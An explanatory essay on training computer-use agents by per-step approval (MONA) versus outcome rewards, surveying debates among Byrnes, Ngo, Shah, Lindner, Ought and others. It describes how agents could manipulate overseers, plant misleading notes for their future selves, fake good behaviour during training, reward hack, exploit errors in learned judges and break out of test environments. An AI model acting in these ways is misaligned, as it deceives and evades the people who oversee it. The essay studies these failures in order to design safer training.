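Ngo and Shah traced much of their disagreement to how people approve of things. Ngo thought an overseer would have to predict an action's consequences and judge how good they were. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one person and using the organs to save five others, and he doubted that they decide this by comparing outcomes. An overseer would be relying on a habit or rule of this kind if they rejected opening a stranger's reservation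 without calculating whether it would help get a table.

This kind of judgement works well for tasks with familiar rules, but less well for a project like Ngo's example of building a rocket, where the overseer has to know months ahead which nuts and bolts will matter. Ngo argued that forecasts detailed enough to pick the right bolts could also reproduce whatever the agent might later use to manipulate the overseer. This problem is at least as serious in outcome training, because the overseer sees the manipulative material itself.

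Shah's defence also assumed an overseer more capable than the agent, for example a person with several AI helpers. When the agent is more capable than its overseer, he didn't expect myopic training to be much better than ordinary RL, if at all, at making the agent generalise as intended. The MONA paper, which he co-wrote five years later, presents a more hopeful view of strongly superhuman agents, but its method still requires the overseer to evaluate each step accurately.

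### Goals that training didn't intend

Ngo's point about thinking ahead matters most if the agent has goals of its own. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might reason about its goals and how it works, then choose a single step that commits its future selves to a plan. A computer-use agent could do this by writing misleading instructions in a notes file it will read later. MONA doesn't reward the later results, but training might still favour agents that would think of this, because they are good at their work in other ways.

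A commenter compared this to an economic model in which each generation looks after its own interests but can still want to restrict what the next one does, even though it doesn't value that generation's welfare for its own sake. A member of the MONA team hoped there would be little conflict between an agent's successive steps, because the overseer approves steps that serve a long-term plan, but thought a bad enough overseer could cause it.

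Byrnes describes how approval could give an agent long-term goals. During a long thinking step, the agent learns to predict what its auditors will say. Their verdict depends partly on what they expect to happen after the step, so the agent also forms expectations about the future. Because those expectations correlate with its scores, the agent may come to want some of the expected outcomes for their own sake.

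In the booking example, an agent that aims for approval and an agent that aims to get the table by any means would both click "Book". Training corrects the second agent only when the two aims lead to different actions, for example when the restaurant is full. PRO-CUA could have collected at most about 51,000 screens in a run. If the aims led to different actions on one screen in 10,000, a run of that size would include about five such screens.

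Byrnes concedes that training will discourage the agent from sacrificing immediate approval for something it wants later, if it ever does so. But as long as the same actions serve both approval and the long-term goal, training strengthens both aims. He fears that a very capable agent could first put its long-term goal ahead of approval in a situation unlike any in training, and succeed before anyone could correct it.

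Short episodes may not prevent this. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes the motives for such scheming more likely, even when the training episodes are short. This seems to apply to MONA, which updates the agent one step at a time but rewards steps that look likely to be useful much later.

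Karnofsky agreed that an approval-trained agent could develop unintended goals, but thought this "noticeably less likely" to cause trouble than reinforcing the pursuit of unintended outcomes. Outcome training can do the latter when a power-seeking action happens to earn reward. Karnofsky also suggested that approval might reduce the harm if an agent learns the wrong goal from something that usually accompanies reward. Byrnes thought that was possible, but said it would only show that outcome training was even worse.

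Byrnes is sceptical of approval training because he thinks it leaves the problem largely unsolved, but he doesn't claim that outcome training produces better goals. He would rather work on methods that change an AI's motivations directly, and he doesn't think approval training makes those methods any easier.

Byrnes's argument is also weaker for an agent that learned almost everything by imitating human text. He would mostly expect such an agent to plan only in ways that people typically do, which don't include launching a coup against humanity. Current computer-use agents start from imitation but then go through a good deal of reinforcement learning, so they fall between this case and the one he worries about.

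Unintended goals can also come from other parts of training, a problem that outcome-trained agents share. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers give a model a "character", it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

### When a learned overseer departs from the real one

In 2026, Byrnes wrote about approval again in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. IDA (iterated distillation and amplification) is a family of methods that Christiano proposed for building approval-directed agents, though Byrnes doesn't think the methods would work very well. The post builds on a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski, who described approval as a way to stop an agent from manipulating the person it is meant to please.

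If an agent tries to get a high future rating from a person, it has a reason to deceive or brainwash that person. Demski proposes that the agent instead evaluate each plan by what the person thinks of it now. A plan to brainwash the person then scores badly, because the person hasn't been brainwashed yet and doesn't want to be.

Byrnes discusses a design in which the agent, unlike one trained with MONA, consults the overseer's judgement while it is still deciding what to do. A person couldn't keep up. Byrnes notes that one human considers several plans per second, so an AI doing useful amounts of work might need billions or trillions of evaluations. Its plans might also be in a form nobody can read. The agent would therefore need a learned substitute for the person.

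Byrnes thinks people already have something similar. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. This counts against the plan even if Alex is certain he could get away with it, though other motives might still outweigh it.

The example shows that a capable mind can work this way, but Alex acts on what he believes Hugh values, and he may be wrong. Byrnes asks what happens when the learned substitute for a person's judgement differs from that person's real judgement, and says he doesn't know whether the human example offers a solution. A commenter saw no feedback loop that would correct the imagined approval if it differed from what was good.

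Suppose a substitute for a person learns from that person's verdicts on restaurant bookings, and the person has rejected every attempt to open a stranger's reservation. The substitute might learn that other people's reservations are private, or only that pages with an unfamiliar layout are bad, since both rules fit the verdicts. If the restaurant redesigns its website so that the reservation pages look familiar, a substitute that learned the second rule will approve opening strangers' reservations. The agent may then not ask the real person, because the substitute has already approved.

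A judge model used for per-step approval can make the same mistake, but it is separate from the agent, so the developer can compare its verdicts with a person's. Suppose that before training, 2% of the agent's steps are ones the judge approves but a person would reject. An audit of 1,000 steps would find about 20 of them. Training rewards those steps, so their share might grow to 20%, and a later audit of 1,000 steps would find about 200. By then the error does more damage but is easier to detect. A developer who audits only at the start would miss the increase.

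How the developer updates the judge also matters. A commenter on the MONA blog post proposed that a weaker but trusted model make the decisions with advice from a stronger model, which would earn reward only when the weaker one approved of its advice. A member of the MONA team replied that if the developer also trained the weaker model to succeed at the task, it would learn to accept all the advice and stop being a check on the stronger one. The commenter answered that the stronger model would still earn nothing for ideas the weaker model couldn't understand. That may be true early in training, but rewarding the weaker model for success would tend to teach it to accept any advice that works, even advice it doesn't understand. The developer can avoid this by updating the judge on a person's verdicts instead.

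Outcome training has the same problem whenever a learned model decides whether the agent succeeded. In *ProgRM*, for example, the outcome reward model sometimes counted failures as successes. Ordinary RL makes such errors more dangerous, because the agent can spend many steps reaching a situation that the model misjudges. A program that looks up the reservation can't diverge from a person's judgement in this way, but it also doesn't penalize the agent for cancelling a stranger's table, which the person would object to.

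## Which computer tasks remain feasible

Per-step approval can teach an agent a computer task if an overseer can recognise a useful step before seeing its result. The overseer only has to score useful steps higher, on average, than the other steps the agent proposes. It doesn't have to think of the useful steps itself or be certain that they will work.

Restaurant bookings easily meet this condition, because anyone who has used a few websites can see that clicking "Book" is more promising than clicking "Menu". Choosing a cache size for a database often doesn't, because even an expert may have to try both 4 and 6 gigabytes to find out which is faster.

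Most tasks fall somewhere between these two. Approval suits a task better when the agent can undo its errors. It can fix a wrong formula in a copy of a spreadsheet within minutes, but it can't recall a wrong email to 3,000 customers. It also helps if results arrive early enough to guide the agent's later steps. A faulty program often crashes within seconds, whereas it may take thirty years to find out whether a pension fund was a good choice. Finally, the overseer's job is easier when people already know what good work looks like, as accountants do when they reconcile two ledgers.

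### Trial and error under approval

Early results help even though MONA keeps results out of the approval score, because MONA only stops the training process from crediting a step with what happened after it. The agent still sees what happened and can adapt, and the overseer can approve of how it adapts.

Suppose a company's payroll program gives the wrong total for March, and the agent has to find the fault.

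| Step | What the agent knows beforehand | Approval | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off rounding and run March again | The total is wrong | 0.8 | The total is still wrong |
| Check how many days the program counts in March | Rounding isn't the cause | 0.8 | It counts 30 instead of 31 |
| Correct the number of days | The day count is wrong | 0.9 | The total is right |

The rounding test doesn't find the fault, but it still gets 0.8 because it was sensible to try. It would have received the same score if rounding had been the cause. Ordinary RL that counted later rewards in full would give it 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.5.

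Switching off rounding again after the first test would be pointless. An overseer who sees the history might rate that step 0.1, so training teaches the agent to try something else when a test rules out its first idea.

The agent loses some knowledge that it could have gained from outcomes. Suppose 70% of the wrong totals in this program come from dates and 30% from rounding, and each check takes ten minutes. Starting with rounding takes 17 minutes on average, and starting with dates takes 13. Ordinary RL could discover the faster order if it rewarded quick repairs. An agent trained on approval would learn it only if the overseer knew which fault was more common. If the overseer didn't know, the agent could find the pattern in the company's records and point it out for the overseer to check. In this example, training on approval adds at most four minutes per fault on average and doesn't stop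 the agent from repairing the program.

The overseer has to judge a failed test by what the agent knew when it ran the test. The human labels that Wan and colleagues used can depend on what the agent does later, which MONA doesn't allow. A detour counts as correct if the agent later recovers, but as an error if it harms the final result or if a later step relies on its wrong result.

### Sorting the tasks

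| Task | Can approval teach it? | Main reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings, forms and office administration | Yes | People know the steps, and the agent can correct most errors before it submits anything | Experiments on short web tasks; argument for long workflows |
| Routine coding and data analysis | Probably | Specialists can judge a test or a method in advance, and programs give quick results | A two-step coding experiment; otherwise argument |
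| Literature review | Probably | There are accepted ways to search for studies and weigh them | Argument |
| Performance tuning, trading and game play | Up to good human practice, and perhaps beyond it | People can measure results much better than they can predict them | Argument |
| Long research projects | Uncertain | Experts can judge proposals, but may lack the context to judge individual steps | Argument on both sides |

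The evidence is strongest for bookings, because PRO-CUA's agents improved on live websites, though only in short attempts. An office workflow may take hundreds of actions. The argument for teaching it through approval is that most of those actions are still familiar.

The evidence that coding remains feasible is MONA's success in Test-driven Development, a two-step task that Farquhar and colleagues designed. Fixing a real bug might take dozens of edits, but a programmer can judge many of them by reading the code and the latest error message.

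In data analysis, judging a step before its outcome is known can help. Suppose an agent must decide whether to leave out customers whose ages are missing. An analyst should make that decision before seeing how it changes the answer. If the reward depended on whether a manager liked the final report, the agent could learn to leave out whichever customers made the report less appealing.

Ought uses literature review as an example of work that people trust because of how it was done. To find out whether iron supplements would help, a reader might first decide which supplements and benefits matter, then search for studies. For each study, the reader asks whether it covers similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and how likely it is to be biased. The reader discards weak studies and combines the rest, or broadens the question and starts again if none remain.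 An overseer can judge each of these steps without knowing whether iron supplements help. Accuracy is the weak point. A misread study can look convincing in the summary, so the overseer has to compare some claims with the original papers.

Tuning a database's performance is harder because a good engineer may have no opinion about which setting to try next. Ten settings with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations. An overseer can approve of changing one setting at a time, measuring the speed and keeping any improvement. The agent can then tune the database by experiment, but training won't teach it to recognize promising combinations that the overseer can't.

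Trading has the same limit, and its results are also noisy. An overseer can approve sound analysis and sensible risk controls, but usually can't tell which of two reasonable trades will make more money. Games are the clearest example of this limit, because the score is exact and a program can play millions of times.

### Giving up Move 37

AlphaGo's Move 37 is the usual example of what is lost by training on approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept that loss, but still think that agents trained with MONA could have strongly superhuman abilities. They expect some of this to come from speed and scale. For example, an auditor who knows how to match invoices with payments may have time to check only 200 out of 40,000. An agent could check them all, and any auditor could easily approve of that.

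Filan, who follows computer Go, told Lindner that Move 37 may not be a good example. Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's opponent, was away from the board when the program played it. When he came back, he thought about the move for a long time rather than dismissing it as a blunder. Commentators found it unusual but not foolish, though they couldn't tell that it was the best move. Filan thought a top player in 2016 might have rated it highly, but a strong amateur wouldn't have.

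He thought some openings that Go programs have discovered were better examples. A move can look bad until someone plays out the next ten or so moves of a game that typically lasts about 200. An overseer who could explore that far ahead might approve a move that looked wrong at first.

Filan suggested an experiment to measure how much capability is lost by training on approval instead of outcomes. A developer would train a Go program with MONA, using the judgement of another program that plays like a strong amateur, and see how far the new program surpassed that level. Lindner liked the idea, though his team had no plans to run the experiment. He expected the program to miss some exceptional moves, but thought it could still become significantly superhuman with a good enough overseer, because people are much better at evaluating moves than at inventing them.

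If the overseer's scores were exact, the proof that MONA can improve on an expert would guarantee that the new program played at least as well as the amateur. The proof doesn't show how much better the program would play.

Go may also make surprising strategies look safer than they are elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues point out that Move 37 was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified, so any legal way of winning is a real win. In computer tasks, an agent might succeed through a brilliant method or by exploiting a flaw in the reward, and its overseer may be unable to tell which. If a trading agent's profits rise for reasons nobody understands, it may have found a pattern in prices, or it may be misleading other traders. A training method that rules out both makes more sense for trading than for Go.

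PRO-CUA's results support the idea that judging is easier than acting, but its agents are far too weak to show whether approval can lead to superhuman performance. Heath concludes from the work on Camera Dropbox that the main engineering problem is now the overseer, which needs enough foresight to teach the task without reintroducing reward hacking.

### Whether the cost could be total

Steven Byrnes expects a much greater loss of capability. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he calls it "potentially infinite" for advanced AI, meaning that an agent trained this way might be unable to do anything significant, such as develop cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distances. He thought the systems of 2023 might lose nothing or even improve, because they weren't very good at figuring things out anyway.

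Byrnes notes that approval training gives the agent no reason to care whether the project succeeds. He thinks comparing the agent to an uncommitted employee understates its strangeness, because even an uncommitted employee cares a little about what happens after sending an email, since someone may reply. He compares the agent instead to a person who believes, every time they write an email, that the world will end just before they press "Send" and that their boss will then judge the draft. This person cares about a possible reply only because the boss may have thought about it in advance.

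The boss also knows less about the project. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but the boss can't easily tell because she hasn't followed the design. Byrnes thinks she would have to be able to pick it out of a thousand or a million similar proposals as the one that moves the project forward, and not just confirm that it is sensible, because the agent itself isn't trying to move the project forward. That could mean repeating much of the agent's work.

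He expects particular trouble with steps that gather information. Suppose the lidar agent proposes paying $225 for a laser safety standard because it isn't sure how to calculate a legal limit. The overseer can't see whether the agent is really unsure. Training will therefore reward purchases that look as if they would resolve the agent's uncertainty, whether or not they actually would.

Byrnes's standard for the overseer is probably too high for an agent built from a language model. Such an agent has learned from human writing what engineers ask their suppliers, so it doesn't choose at random from a million questions. Many of its proposals will be relevant before approval training begins, and the overseer only has to score the better ones somewhat higher. Byrnes's objection becomes stronger the longer approval training continues, because the agent may drift towards questions that look relevant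 only to someone who doesn't know the project.

In ordinary computer use, the overseer can often see what the agent knows. If a restaurant's opening hours appeared three screens ago, the overseer can give the agent a low score for looking them up again. The overseer has no such record of an agent's hours of private reasoning about lasers. An agent that buys documents it doesn't need will make the project more expensive, but it can still finish. It may be unable to finish if it never asks an essential question because the overseer wouldn't see the point of it.

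Lindner is more optimistic about research. He told Filan that he often reads a student's proposal and recognises a great idea that he wouldn't have had himself. He thought this kind of feedback could produce an agent much better at research than he is, especially if the feedback came from stronger researchers. He would let the agent work for perhaps an hour and judge whether its approach was good, rather than let it work for a day and judge the result. He hoped such agents could help automate AI alignment research, but did not claim they would match the best that outcome training might achieve.

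His comparison leaves out the difference that matters most to Byrnes. A student usually wants the experiment to work, and will abandon an approved plan when it starts to fail. An agent trained on approval learns to abandon the plan only if the overseer would approve of that too. In the payroll example, both the agent and the overseer can see the failed test, but in a research project, only the agent might have enough context to recognise the first sign of failure.

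### What the progress in mathematics and coding shows

Recent progress in mathematics and coding seems to support Byrnes, because developers have relied heavily on rewarding outcomes that a program can check. He and colleagues note that, in mathematical reasoning, the GRPO algorithm uses only an outcome reward, such as whether the answer is right. Lindner told Filan that developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, often give a reward only at the end. It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from these rewards, because developers also improve the underlying models and the data, and increase the amount of training.

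Yet MONA allows many of the same rewards. A model takes no outside action while it writes a proof or a short program, so a developer can treat the whole answer as one step. The developer can then check the answer and reward it immediately, without passing credit between steps. Success on these tasks shows that outcomes can teach a model to reason well, but not that an agent has to be rewarded for the distant results of its actions.

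When a long answer is treated as one step, MONA can't prevent hacks inside it. Lindner raised the possibility that a model could learn to write odd or misleading things in its chain of thought because they help it reach a rewarded answer.

Progress on longer coding tasks is harder to explain without outcome rewards. If an agent edits forty files and runs the tests after each change, every test run ends a step because it gives the agent new information. Rewarding the agent for passing the final tests would mean rewarding all the earlier steps for a later result, which MONA doesn't allow. A developer could still reward each edit for the tests it fixes immediately, but an edit that breaks several tests now to simplify the program later would be rewarded only if the overseer approved it.

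Chatbots are some evidence that a model trained by approval of single responses can still be useful. They help with a wide range of work, and Lindner said that developers who train them on human feedback typically optimise one response at a time, which he considers close to MONA already. But someone who rates a chatbot's answer can usually read the conversation that led to it, while Byrnes's overseer may have missed months of work. Byrnes's claim that approving each step could make an agent useless looks wrong for routine computer tasks, and nobody has tested it on anything like the lidar project.

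### When results come too late

Ought reached almost the opposite conclusion about long projects. It argued that collecting data on outcomes is somewhere between expensive and impossible for decades-long forecasts, public policy and research on AI alignment. Developers who trained only on outcomes would make faster progress in areas with quick feedback, such as persuading people in short conversations or keeping them watching videos, than on predicting a vaccine's effects over several decades.

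A developer can't wait for the real outcome of a task like this. The realistic alternative to approving steps is to reward something available sooner, such as experts' agreement with the forecast, but the agent may learn to exploit that substitute. Lidar is a less extreme case because engineers can build and measure a prototype long before the cheaper sensor reaches the market.

Ought's proposal depends on dividing a long task into short pieces that make sense on their own, and Ought calls this the fundamental problem. Its example of trust without past results is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. A literature review also divides fairly well, but the question to the bolt supplier doesn't, because its value depends on everything else in the aeroplane. Ought and Byrnes disagree mostly about how much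 important work is like that question.

Late results also make it harder to check the overseer's judgment. Suppose an overseer approves forecasts that extend the latest trend, and those forecasts are usually wrong after twenty years. The agent will learn to make them, and nobody will discover the mistake for twenty years. A developer could look for such biases by testing the agent on old questions, but the answers may already be in the language model's training data. Approval lets the developer train the agent when outcomes aren't available, but it isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

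The experiments of 2025 and 2026 don't test Ought's argument, because their tasks took a few dozen actions at most and the results were available almost immediately.

Ought also expected strong pressure to optimise systems for their overall results, and computer-use agents are now an example. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an agent that learns from outcomes without any step scores. Each training task starts in an environment that the developer can reset to the same state. The agent makes several attempts, and a program scores each one from 0 to 1 by examining the final state. Everything the agent wrote during an attempt then gets the same credit, based on how that attempt compares with the others.

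### Combining outcomes with approval

A developer could reward outcomes only for narrow skills in closed test environments, and train the agent's real-world steps on approval. The agent might practise choosing dates from calendars, writing database queries, or booking tables on a copy of a restaurant's website. Because the developer controls the copy, a checker can compare all the reservations before and after each attempt, and give a reward of 0 if the agent has changed anyone else's.

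Practicing each skill would make the agent more reliable. If a booking requires five skills and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete about 59% of bookings (0.9⁵). If practice raises each to 98%, it will complete about 90% (0.98⁵).

The agent could also learn things that no overseer can predict. After tuning thousands of test databases, it might have a good idea of which settings will work on a new one. The overseer could approve testing those settings on a copy, and keeping them if the copy ran faster, without sharing the agent's intuition. But practice in a closed environment can't teach the agent what the environment leaves out, such as how suppliers answer emails or how a real market reacts to a large order.

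Training inside the test environment is ordinary RL, so the agent again has an incentive to prepare hacks over many steps, except for hacks that need something the environment leaves out. An agent that learns to fool checkers there may then look for weaknesses in its overseer. The environment may also fail to contain the agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be working in separate environments.

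Keeping the skills narrow probably improves safety more than keeping the environment closed. An agent has little chance to practise long schemes in a ten-click calendar task, but many chances in a simulated office job with 250 actions and several colleagues to persuade, even if the colleagues aren't real. The developer could also design the approval stage to expose tricks the agent learned in the test environment. For example, if the agent practised booking restaurants on a copied website, approval training should include many cases where the restaurant is full.

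Another option is to put the outcome-trained skill in a separate model. Ought mentions researcher Eric Drexler's picture of AI, in which many services have clearly defined roles but each learns from outcomes. The main agent could learn its computer tasks entirely from approval and call a separate database tuner when needed. The agent would then get no practice at exploiting the tuner's reward.

The overseer would still have to decide when the agent may use such a tool. Filan worried about an agent that hands its work to another optimiser, which could be a program, a company or another person. The overseer may correctly predict that the optimiser will achieve its target but fail to foresee that it will do so in a harmful way. Lindner agreed that if the overseer approves the handoff only because the optimiser will achieve its target, the approval reintroduces outcome reward. A database tuner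 is easier to approve than a program told to increase profits, because there are fewer harmful ways to make a database faster.

Developers can also limit what the tool can change. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an RL agent that manages a data centre's workload and can take any action within a safe range, but none outside it. An agent with general access to a computer is much harder to confine this way.

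Ought describes a mixture with less outcome training for an AI that advises on business decisions. The adviser learns from decisions that people judged good in advance, and a model that predicts long-term results chooses between options that look equally good. Outcome training can still affect that choice, even though people have already accepted all the options. In the spreadsheet example, an overseer might give the thorough check and the lax check the same score of 0.7. A predictor trained on how well the merges passed their checks would then choose the lax one every time.
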